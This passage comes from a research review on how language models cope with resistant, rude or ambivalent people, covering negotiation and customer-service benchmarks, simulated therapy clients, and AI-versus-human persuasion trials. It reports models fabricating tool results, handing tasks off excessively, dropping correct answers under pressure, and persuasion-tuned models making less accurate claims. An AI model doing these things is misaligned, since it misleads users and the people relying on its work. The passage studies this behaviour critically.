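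The exact percentages are approximate. GPT-4.1 labelled the strategies, and the researchers then merged 72 labels into 12 categories. Average agreement between GPT-4.1 and human reviewers on a sample was only 0.62. But a few mislabelled turns can't explain a gap between 30% and under 5%, and the gap fits with o3's failure to ask its human targets questions in MindGames.

People typically settled at $230,000, exactly halfway between the limits, and the models between $225,000 and $228,500. We can learn little from these prices about the models' skill or whether listening helped, because the same model played both sides, and a low price is as much a success for the buyer as a failure for the seller.

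In a second experiment, which tests adaptation more directly, Shah and colleagues changed the prompts to put one side in a strong position, with good alternatives and no hurry, or a weak one. The table shows the median price in thousands of dollars when the models also had details of the house and of recent sales nearby.

| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
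| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

Prices should be higher when the seller's bargaining position is strong or the buyer's is weak. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini reached the same price in all four situations. o4-mini went the wrong way, getting $8,700 more for a seller desperate to sell than for one who could wait. Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices clearly moved in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's position changed.

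These negotiators adapted poorly to their own circumstances, even though their prompts described those circumstances plainly, so it would be surprising if they read an opponent well. However, no people took part in this second experiment. The buyers' prompts also named $225,000 as a target price, which may explain why so many of the models' opening offers and final prices landed there. Shah and colleagues conclude that bargaining ability doesn't improve with better models, but they tested only four small models, all well behind those of late 2026.

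### Customers who make the job harder

Companies increasingly use language models as service agents, which look up information and make bookings by sending commands to other software. Their customers can be rude or confusing even when they want exactly what the agent provides. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built simulated customers with four kinds of difficult behaviour:

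- Asking for unavailable services. The customer wants a window seat, for example, but the booking system has no way to reserve one.
- Going off on tangents. The customer chats about unrelated things and complains if the agent ignores this.
- Impatience. The customer insults, threatens or hurries the agent after a failure or delay.
- Incomplete messages. The customer writes "Book train, 2" or sends a sentence before finishing it.

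The agents worked on 89 travel and restaurant bookings from the MultiWOZ dataset and 157 airline and shopping tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. A task counted as a success only if the database ended up exactly as it should. The researchers checked that the customer eventually supplied all the necessary information in every conversation, and reran any conversation where this didn't happen. The failures therefore come from how the agents handled difficult customers.

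The table gives success rates on the MultiWOZ bookings. The last column gives the drop in each model's success rate as a share of its rate with cooperative customers, averaged over all five models and both sets of tasks. A fall from 60% to 45% is a loss of a quarter.

| Customer | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4.1-nano | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 92.7% | 77.8% | 62.6% | 48.3% | 23.6% | – |
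| Goes off on tangents | 89.3% | 57.3% | 49.4% | 27.2% | 9.8% | 29% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 88.2% | 69.9% | 48.6% | 26.1% | 14.7% | 18% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 89.3% | 62.4% | 54.8% | 47.2% | 16.9% | 12% |
| Gets impatient | 90.7% | 69.4% | 47.5% | 41.0% | 26.7% | 11% |

Small talk hurt agents' performance far more than insults did. Agents with a chatty customer more often failed to make any booking. GPT-4.1-nano tended to ignore the chat, which drew complaints, and then ran out of the 30 steps allowed per task. When customers asked for something unavailable, several models kept rereading the software's instructions as if they had missed a command. Qwen3-235B didn't do this, but it more often made up results from the software. Incomplete messages led agents to use command options that didn't exist.

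Every model apologised much more when the customer was angry. Shim and colleagues attribute this to training on human preferences, which may also be why models sometimes abandon a correct answer under pressure. Each apology used up a step and delayed the booking, and delay was one cause of the customer's anger. Llama and the two Qwen models apologised most, and their performance also dropped more with impatient customers than GPT-4.1-mini's did. This is only a correlation across a few models, but it makes sense because a customer who is angry about a delay mainly wants the booking made.

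The small loss from impatience may also be misleading. The simulated customer gets angry only after a failure or delay, so an agent that finishes quickly may never face an angry customer. Once angry, the customer stays cynical until the end whatever the agent says, so trying to calm them down earns the agent no credit. The test measures whether an agent can keep working while someone is rude to it.

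Difficult behaviours did more harm in combination. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on the MultiWOZ bookings barely dropped with any single behaviour, but it fell from 92.7% to 76.1% when customers both went off on tangents and sent incomplete messages. When the researchers instead used an ordinary prompt to give the simulated customer the same two behaviours, the agent succeeded 87.6% of the time, so prompting alone seems to produce a fairly easy customer. Nine human judges also preferred the more elaborate simulation in about 70% of comparisons.

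Models handle difficult customers much better after training on conversations with them. Shim and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only on successful conversations with cooperative customers. It succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. After the model was also trained on all four kinds of difficult customer, it succeeded with 85.7% of those who asked for unavailable services and did no worse with cooperative customers.

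### Vague, contradictory and realistic users

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies users who are hard to understand. A simulated user asks an ambiguous question, such as one about a name that several people share, and the model can ask up to five questions before it answers. The same user might respond clearly, vaguely or with contradictions.

| User | Qwen 3.5 Flash: correct | Turns | Llama 4 Maverick: correct | Turns |
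|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 71.1% | 1.1 | 77.5% | 1.6 |
| Vague | 67.1% | 2.0 | 77.4% | 2.0 |
| Contradictory | 67.1% | 2.3 | 76.9% | 2.5 |

Because the questions were the same for all three kinds of user, the extra turns must be a response to the user's behaviour, so both models adapt in at least a basic way. For Llama 4 Maverick, the extra turns nearly made up for the poor answers. Qwen 3.5 Flash more than doubled its turns with contradictory users but still lost 4 points. The number of turns doesn't show whether a model found a better question or just repeated the old one. Ta and colleagues also scored the conversations, deducting points for wordiness and unhelpful questions, and both models scored lower as users became more difficult.

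All of these users are simulations, and researchers decided in advance how they would misbehave. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a way to learn the behaviour from real conversations. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates instructions for simulated users. The program scores well if the resulting conversations resemble human ones on 19 features, such as message length and how often the user pushes back, and if the simulated users vary as people do. The best programs generated instructions to leave out the order number at first, answer one question at a time or type in lower-case shorthand.

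Judges who read shopping conversations thought these users were human 80.4% of the time, about the same as for real people (80.0%), compared with only 46.5% for the standard simulated users. The standard users differed most from real ones in writing style and in how they reacted to the agent's mistakes. The second difference matters for work on hostility because mistakes are an obvious cause of anger.

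The researchers then trained two copies of the same agent, one with only standard simulated users and one with some of the more realistic ones added. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained with the added users completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other. It also took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6%. If each agent had about half of the chats, the difference in completed tasks could easily be due to chance. The result is still valuable because the agents were tested on real people, and the low success rates suggest that real people are much harder to deal with than most simulated users.

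Service tests cover only part of what a persuader has to do, because they don't require the agent to work out why a customer is being difficult or to change what the customer wants. These customers already want a ticket or a refund, and the agent succeeds by keeping track of the task despite distractions. A persuader needs that skill too, for instance to return to blood donation after Ruth asks about parking. But if Ruth asked about parking to avoid the subject, answering her question and returning to the form wouldn't help much.

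### Ending the conversation

A persuader can also respond to hostility by withdrawing. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations in its consumer chat apps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the feature is for extreme cases in which a user is persistently harmful or abusive. Claude may end a chat only if the user asks it to, or if several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. It isn't supposed to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

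The user can't send new messages in the ended conversation, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Withdrawal is therefore only a minor inconvenience to the user, and an abusive user can easily resume.

Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case things can go well or badly for its models, though it says it is highly uncertain whether they have any moral status. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company found that the model strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks, showed a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. These reasons concern the model's possible interests, so the feature wasn't designed to make Claude more persuasive or to calm users down.

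Claude's ability to end conversations remains in use. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, to take effect on 12 November. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that the rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and research. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, cites a social media reply from a member of Claude's developer team saying that ending the conversation would remain the main way of dealing with abuse.

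Claude's instructions for dealing with hostile users amount to refusing, redirecting several times and then leaving. It is sensible to leave only as a last resort, because models that can hand over a difficult customer may do it too readily. The agents that Shim and colleagues tested on τ-bench transferred tasks to a human excessively when customers were uncooperative. The researchers dropped the eight tasks in which a transfer was the right answer, since an agent could have passed those just by giving up.

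A persuader who leaves early gives up any chance of agreement in that conversation, but may also stop the argument from hardening the target's position. If a volunteer thanks Dana and hangs up, she might be more willing to listen next year. Anthropic could study something similar by checking whether users behave better in the chats they start after Claude ends one, but as of October 2026 it hadn't even published how often Claude ends chats, according to Goa.

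## Simulated therapy clients who resist

Trainee counsellors need practice with difficult clients, but their mistakes can harm people in distress, and practising on them is sometimes unethical. Researchers therefore have language models play the client. They also use simulated clients to score model counsellors and sometimes to train them, much as PersuArena trains persuaders on simulated targets. Faults in the simulation can then spread to both trainees and models. For example, if the simulated client gives in to lectures, both learn that lecturing works.

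A simulated client needs to react to the counsellor's tactics as well as sound resistant. In Patterson and Forgatch's experiment, clients resisted more when therapists taught and confronted them and less when therapists stopped. If a simulated client resists for six turns whatever the counsellor does and then agrees, it may sound authentic, but no one can learn from it which tactics work.

### Clients who give in too soon

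Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, measured how quickly simulated clients are persuaded. They took 86 clients from recorded sessions and had GPT-3.5 play each one in several ways. GPT-3.5 also played the counsellor. Experts on the research team rated the realism of some sessions from 1 to 5.

| How the client is simulated | Average turns until motivated to change | Motivated by turn 20 | Realism |
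|---|---|---|---|
| From the problem alone | 6.6 | 100% | – |
| From an example session | 7.6 | 100% | – |
| From a full profile | 9.8 | 96% | 2.38 |
| From a profile and a list of possible actions | 9.9 | 94% | 2.50 |
| With the researchers' own system | 18.6 | 69% | 3.16 |
| Recorded client | 27.6 | 48% | 4.72 |

The recorded clients used as the standard of realism were actors in training videos. Although the selected videos showed good counselling, these clients took far longer to persuade than the simulated ones.

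Telling a model to be stubborn may barely help. In a small test, Yang and colleagues varied simulated clients' receptivity, or openness to other people's opinions, and experts rated it as 1 (low), 3 (medium) or 5 (high). Among clients meant to have low receptivity, those simulated from a profile and a list of actions averaged 5.0, while those simulated with Yang and colleagues' method averaged 1.3. A likely cause of the high ratings is that developers train models to be agreeable, and this carries over into the characters they play.

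Yang and colleagues use rules to decide when the client changes its mind. The client begins by denying or playing down the problem. It starts to consider change only when the counsellor mentions the motivation in its profile, such as a daughter's asthma. It becomes ready to plan once the counsellor has dealt with the beliefs holding it back. At each turn, the system also picks an action at random, such as denying, blaming or hesitating. The probabilities depend on both the conversation and how often similar recorded clients took each action.

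The client's progress therefore depends on what the counsellor finds out, which is better than making the client simply stubborn. But the first rule only requires the counsellor to mention the right reason. A counsellor who lectured a smoker about his daughter's asthma could apparently make as much progress as one who asked about her. Choosing actions at random makes the overall amount of denial realistic, but doesn't ensure that each denial has a cause.

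### Why simple remedies fail

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, tested whether better prompts or training on human conversations make simulated people more realistically inconsistent and uncollaborative. They used 300 excerpts from meetings and debates rather than therapy. A model read the conversation so far and wrote the next 30 turns for all the speakers. Another model then counted inconsistent and uncollaborative behaviours in the simulated turns and the real ones.

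| Average number per 30 turns | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 trained on human conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive answers | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Interruptions | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 never dodged a question or interrupted. All of its persistent disagreement came from one set of formal debates, where it disagreed about four times as often as people did. It can evidently maintain an opposing position when the format requires one, but it doesn't produce the evasion that makes Ruth hard to persuade.

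Models prompted to be awkward became far more awkward than people. The researchers described ten awkward behaviours in the prompt and told the models to match how often these had occurred in the conversation so far. On a 10-point scale of collaborativeness, people scored 5.7. GPT-4.1 scored 8.6 with the ordinary prompt and 1.3 with the list, and Claude Opus 4 fell from 9.9 to 1.4. The version of GPT-4.1 trained on human conversations also scored 5.7, but it repeated itself five times as often as people did, so a realistic average can hide unrealistic behaviour.

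The counts of evasion are probably too high, because the judging model flagged 38 evasive turns in a sample where human annotators found about 17 on average. Overcounting doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 had no evasive turns. The researchers found a similar gap in 25 conversations between people and chatbots, which are closer to counselling. Real users persistently disagreed 0.92 times per excerpt, and simulated users 0.20 times.

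### ResistClient: a motive before each reply

In April 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues, a different team from PersuArena's, tried to give the client's resistance a cause in *Beyond Compliance*. They trained a small model, ResistClient, to show two kinds of cooperation and five kinds of resistance.

| Kind of resistance | What the client does | What tends to provoke it | Count in the training data |
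|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Agrees vaguely without engaging | Open questions that invite it to go deeper | 1,277 |
| Defensive | Questions the counsellor's competence or methods | A threat to its self-image | 975 |
| Emotional | Becomes angry, tearful or despairing | Questions that stir up strong feelings without reassurance | 624 |
| Avoidant | Changes the subject or evades questions | Questions about its main conflicts or its own responsibility | 363 |
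| Controlling | Takes over the conversation and rejects guidance | Advice that threatens its independence | 116 |

Compliant resistance is the easiest kind to mistake for progress. Ruth shows it when she calls blood donation a wonderful idea, and she becomes avoidant when she asks about parking. The model that labelled the training data often marked ordinary cooperation as compliant resistance. The researchers then narrowed the definition to apparent cooperation that gets in the way of the counsellor's questions.

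The training data came from 1,849 sessions in a collection of Chinese counselling conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 summarised each client's problem, vulnerabilities, recent triggers, strengths and what kept the problem going. It then identified a remark by the counsellor that might provoke the client, rewrote the client's reply as resistance and adjusted up to three of the turns that followed. This produced 1,761 sessions with resistance. Four professional counsellors checked samples and helped refine the labels.

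ResistClient learned resistance from dialogue written by a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Open confrontation is rare in that dialogue. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the value Chinese culture places on harmony and see it as a sign that the data are realistic, but it may only reflect what DeepSeek-V3.2 tends to write. The researchers also allowed at most one main episode of resistance per session, which could train ResistClient to stop resisting quickly.

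Before each reply, ResistClient generates reasoning in three steps. The first covers how the client's history might lead to resistance, the second covers what the client is feeling at this point in the conversation, and the third selects a reaction to show. Suppose a counsellor advises a student to tell her parents that she failed an exam. The reasoning might include that she dreads disappointing them and that the advice came before she had finished explaining. The model might then select compliant resistance and generate the reply, "Yes, I suppose I could do that."

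The model first learned to imitate the rewritten sessions. The four counsellors then scored alternative versions of its reasoning and replies, rating each reasoning step, the reply itself and whether the reply matched the chosen reaction. Reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring versions more likely. Scoring the match discourages inconsistent replies, such as thanking the counsellor when the chosen reaction is anger.

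In the first test, several models played clients from the rewritten sessions and received the counsellor's original lines. The researchers checked whether each model resisted at the same points as the client in the data. Experts also rated, from 0 to 3, how well the resistance fitted the context and how sound the reasoning was.

| Model playing the client | Replies that resist | Precision | Recall | Fits the context | Reasoning |
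|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResistClient | 38% | 70% | 79% | 1.58 | 2.61 |
| Same model, imitation only | 39% | 64% | 74% | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 59% | 63% | 1.35 | 2.52 |
| Same model, untrained | 45% | 37% | 49% | 1.04 | 1.88 |

The untrained model resisted most often but usually in the wrong places, so more resistance doesn't make a better simulation. ResistClient had an advantage over GPT-5.1 because it had trained on the same collection of sessions. Its resistance scored only slightly above the middle of the scale for fitting the context, but its reasoning scored much higher, so writing a plausible motive seems easier than resisting at the right moment.

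The second test compared ResistClient with other simulators in complete sessions with the same model counsellor. Clients from Patient-Ψ, which works from a profile but does not treat resistance specially, cooperated in 88% of their replies. Clients from AnnaAgent, which adds random emotions, cooperated in 79%. The figures were 62% for Yang and colleagues' system and 61% for ResistClient, but experts rated ResistClient more realistic, at 2.39 out of 3 compared with 2.01. Liu and colleagues found the resistance of Yang's clients repetitive. Yang's clients did, however, keep slightly closer to their profiles.

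### Evoke-Sim: earning each disclosure

Evoke-Sim, released in August 2026, controls what the simulated client can reveal. Zhu, Wang and colleagues built its 83 client profiles from conversations between real smokers and a chatbot (*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, 2026). Each profile lists the smoker's background, reasons to quit, obstacles and possible next steps.

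An ordinary simulated client has its whole profile in the prompt from the start and may reveal too much. An Evoke-Sim client starts with only the background. After each message from the counsellor, the system adds at most one more item from the profile to the prompt, and only if the counsellor asked about that kind of information. The client therefore can't disclose an item before the system adds it.

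The session has three stages, based on the part of motivational interviewing in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons to change:

1. Within ten client turns, the counsellor has to draw out at least one reason to quit and one obstacle.
2. The client's statements in favour of change have to outweigh those against it. A score covering the last ten client turns rises with the first kind, falls with the second and has to reach 3.
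3. The counsellor can now discuss next steps, and succeeds if the client commits itself to change.

If the counsellor confronts or pressures the client, the client refuses to answer or gives a reason to keep smoking. The client ends the session if the counsellor repeatedly asks for commitment too soon, or if the client's own statements against change become dominant.

The researchers tested three counsellors, all played by GPT-5.2. One was deliberately confrontational, and one used the prompt of MIBot, an existing motivational-interviewing chatbot. The third, MI-Evoke, built on MIBot's prompt and received Evoke-Sim's information about the state of the conversation. GPT-5.2 also rated each counsellor from 1 to 5 on how well it encouraged clients to talk about changing.

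| Counsellor | Ordinary client commits | Evoke-Sim client commits | Rating with ordinary client | Rating with Evoke-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% | 3.94 | 1.06 |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% | 4.93 | 3.90 |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% | 4.90 | 4.94 |

The first row shows that over-compliant simulated clients can make a bad counsellor look effective. A counsellor designed to counsel badly won a commitment from 89% of ordinary simulated clients. It also scored nearly 4 out of 5 for encouraging talk of change, presumably because the clients talked about change so readily.

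Evoke-Sim separates the counsellors far better than ordinary clients do. MI-Evoke's near-perfect result is weak evidence of its skill, because it had access to the signals that determine when the client moves on. Comparing the other two counsellors is fairer, and their success rates differed by 23 points with Evoke-Sim but only 5 with ordinary clients.

Even this result partly follows from the simulation's rules, which make the client resist confrontation. The simulation therefore measures how well a counsellor follows the theory of motivational interviewing, and the evidence for that theory is mixed. For instance, the second-stage score rewards statements in favour of change, but in the pooled studies described earlier, only statements against change predicted outcomes.

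Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown whether success with Evoke-Sim predicts success with people. They could begin with the smokers on whom the profiles are based, since the earlier study recorded how each of them responded to MIBot. If the smokers who benefited most were also those whose simulated versions committed to change, that would be good evidence for the simulation.

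With MIBot as the counsellor, 47% of replies from Evoke-Sim's clients still contained invented facts, compared with 55% for the ordinary clients. The rate for the real smokers was only 7%, partly because their profiles came from the same conversations. Hiding information from a model prevents it from revealing that information too early, but the model can still invent a substitute.

### Model counsellors with simulated clients

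Liu and colleagues had eight models counsel ResistClient. The client resisted in 38% to 52% of its replies, and experts rated the models' handling of resistance between 1.61 and 2.14 out of 3. GPT-5.1 scored 2.04, slightly below two specialised Chinese counselling models, SoulChat2.0 and Psyche-R1. SoulChat2.0 scored highest, but it may have benefited from ResistClient's reinforcement learning, which used conversations with SoulChat2.0.

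The counsellors with higher ratings generally met less resistance, which suggests that ResistClient responds to what the counsellor does. But the experts rated the counsellors after seeing how the client reacted, so the two measures aren't independent. A stricter test would repeat Patterson and Forgatch's reversal experiment on a simulated client. If the simulation is realistic, the client's resistance should rise when the counsellor starts lecturing and fall when the lecturing stops.

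In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 19 model counsellors on another simulated client, CARS. Each CARS client has a set of troubling beliefs, such as that other people look down on it. If the counsellor touches on one of these beliefs in a way that confirms the client's fears, the client is likely to resist. If the topic is unrelated to these beliefs, the client cooperates by default.

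General models such as GPT-5.4 got the best scores from an automated judge, and their simulated clients cooperated in over 70% of turns. Specialised counselling models provoked more argument and denial from theirs. But when clients resisted, the general models mostly explained psychology and asked for information. Qin and colleagues conclude that these models scored well by avoiding difficult subjects.

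CARS rewards avoidance, because a counsellor who avoids the client's troubling beliefs risks little. The same counsellor would fail in Evoke-Sim, where the client leaves unless the counsellor draws out its reasons and obstacles in time. A useful simulated client therefore needs to resist a clumsy counsellor and also withhold progress from one who is merely pleasant.

CARS clients also stayed oddly cooperative while the counsellors explained psychology to them. Patterson and Forgatch's clients resisted teaching, and explaining is a form of it. The models may have explained things more gently than those therapists did, or CARS clients may not react to teaching as people do.

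Human counsellors find resistance difficult too. For *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,836 replies by licensed counsellors to resistant clients in online text sessions. Experienced counsellors rated the replies on four qualities.

| Quality of the reply | Absent | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
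| Respects the client's right to decide | 15% | 72% | 13% |
| Takes the client's side | 12% | 69% | 19% |
| Reflects the client's feelings | 34% | 59% | 7% |
| Gives the conversation a useful direction | 41% | 47% | 12% |

A model that matched these counsellors would therefore still have much room to improve. Models can also fail to recognise a good reply. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, scored only 45% to 59% macro-F1 when rating the same replies, while a small model trained on the experts' ratings scored 77% to 81%. This is a reason to distrust tests in which a model without such training judges the counselling, as in Qin and colleagues' study.

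In an experiment with 43 human counsellors, those who received feedback from the trained model improved their replies to resistance more than a control group did.

### Model counsellors with real people

Real people have tested MIBot as well. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, had 106 smokers talk to a version based on GPT-4o. Most had little confidence that they could quit. The smokers rated themselves from 0 to 10 before the conversation, just after it and a week later.

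| Rating | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that they could quit | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The gains in confidence and importance after a week were statistically significant, but the gain in readiness wasn't. About 60% of the smokers became more confident, and about 14% became less so.

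The study had no control group, which matters especially for the smokers' confidence scores. When researchers select people for low scores, the average tends to rise at the next measurement even if nothing has changed, because some of those people scored lower than usual the first time. The smokers were also paid, so they may have wanted to please the researchers. Ali and colleagues plan a randomised trial comparing MIBot with a simpler digital programme. To show that adapting to resistance helps, they would also need to compare MIBot with a chatbot that covers the same topics without adapting.

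By an automated count, 98% of MIBot's remarks fitted the method of motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in demonstrations of good human counselling. But participants gave it 42 out of 50 for empathy, whereas nurses in another study averaged 46. It scored especially low on interest in the smoker as a whole person, so a counsellor can evidently use the right techniques without making people feel understood.

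Other trials have also had mixed results. Bak, Quan and colleagues' *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) studied people who were ambivalent about their diet. Immediately after talking to a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, they had stronger intentions to change their diet, but their knowledge and perceptions hadn't changed. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial of an assistant that discussed COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant increased readiness to be vaccinated, but its effect on hesitancy remained uncertain. Its developers built it in late 2022, so the trial is weak evidence about current models.

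A larger trial, not specifically about motivational interviewing, followed 1,297 parents whose children were eligible for the HPV vaccine. According to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), talking with a chatbot initially made parents more willing to vaccinate, but ordinary written public health materials had a larger effect. After 15 days, both groups were still more willing than parents who had received no message, but after 45 days, only the group given the written materials was. Neither approach increased the number of parents who reported having their child vaccinated.

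## People who argue back: expert persuaders, conspiracy believers and chatbots

Motivational interviewers avoid arguing for change because they expect an ambivalent client to argue back. In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, language models argue openly for a position, and the people they talk to can object in their own words. The models have changed many minds, but it is less clear whether they do it by answering objections or just by presenting more evidence than a person could.

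### Facts, training and personal details

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated out of 100 how much they agreed with a position, before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers varied the model, its training, the strategy in its prompt and the information it had about the participant. They compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

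Models given only a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more, and no other strategy did as well. Two strategies that involve adjusting to the target did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the target's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the target's experiences and listens without judging. The models may have listened badly, so this doesn't show that listening is a poor tactic.

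Personal details also helped little. Some models received the person's first rating and written explanation of it, and some had training that also used details such as age and party. Using these details added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than 1. But models without them could still read what the person wrote during the conversation, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much answering objections helps.

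Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning to predict text, made more difference. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a possible reply will change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This made open-source Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points.

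Picking replies in this way could be adaptation, because the choice depends on what the person has just said. However, the chosen replies also contained more facts, so the reward model may mainly have learned to favor replies with more facts. Giving it the same draft replies after different objections would help settle this. If it nearly always scored the reply with the most facts highest, it wouldn't be adapting.

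The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well throughout the study, with each additional claim associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but one version of GPT-4o was accurate on only 62% of its claims when prompted to use facts, compared with 78% when it wasn't.

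False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones.

### The contest with expert persuaders

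If persuasion depends on producing facts quickly, AI should beat even skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 6,923 targets and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, targets discussed a British policy proposal by text with either a person or a model, without being told which. The researchers told the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to use the fact-heavy strategy from the levers study.

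The table shows how many points out of 100 each group of human persuaders moved their targets, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
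| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The experts were skilled and had good reason to try. The tournament performers were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. Even so, the best individual in the first two experiments scored an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average.

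AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among targets who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders. These targets didn't necessarily resist during the conversation, though.

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the target. They could also stop an old conversation at any point and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the researchers compared each group with the AI in its own experiment. (The 4.6 in the table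 comes from pooling the experiments.)

The researchers also slowed the AI down. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the constrained condition, the AI waited about as long as a debater and wrote messages of about the same length. Models don't follow instructions about length exactly, so the researchers adjusted the target length every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the conversations already collected, the next target is

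(E − pM) / (1 − p).

Suppose debaters average 50 words and the model has averaged 60 by the halfway point. Its new target is (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40 words, which brings its final average back to 50.

Under these limits, the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and targets rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

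Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI's lead comes from providing more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. But other factors probably matter too. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed-down AI made 12 claims, in longer conversations, to achieve the same result. The debaters may have chosen better facts or responded more directly to the person they were trying to persuade.

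Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the target's values, or questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, though persuaders may have turned to listening when a target was difficult.

A smaller study also suggests that AI's advantage doesn't come from asking questions. According to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), people were better than GPT-4 at asking questions to learn about the other person. GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as they did and offered practical help, such as naming vegan brands. Similarly, o3 succeeded in persuading people in MindGames while asking them very little.

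### A test with real money

In the fourth experiment, targets could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p. More people donated after talking to the AI, and donors gave more on average.

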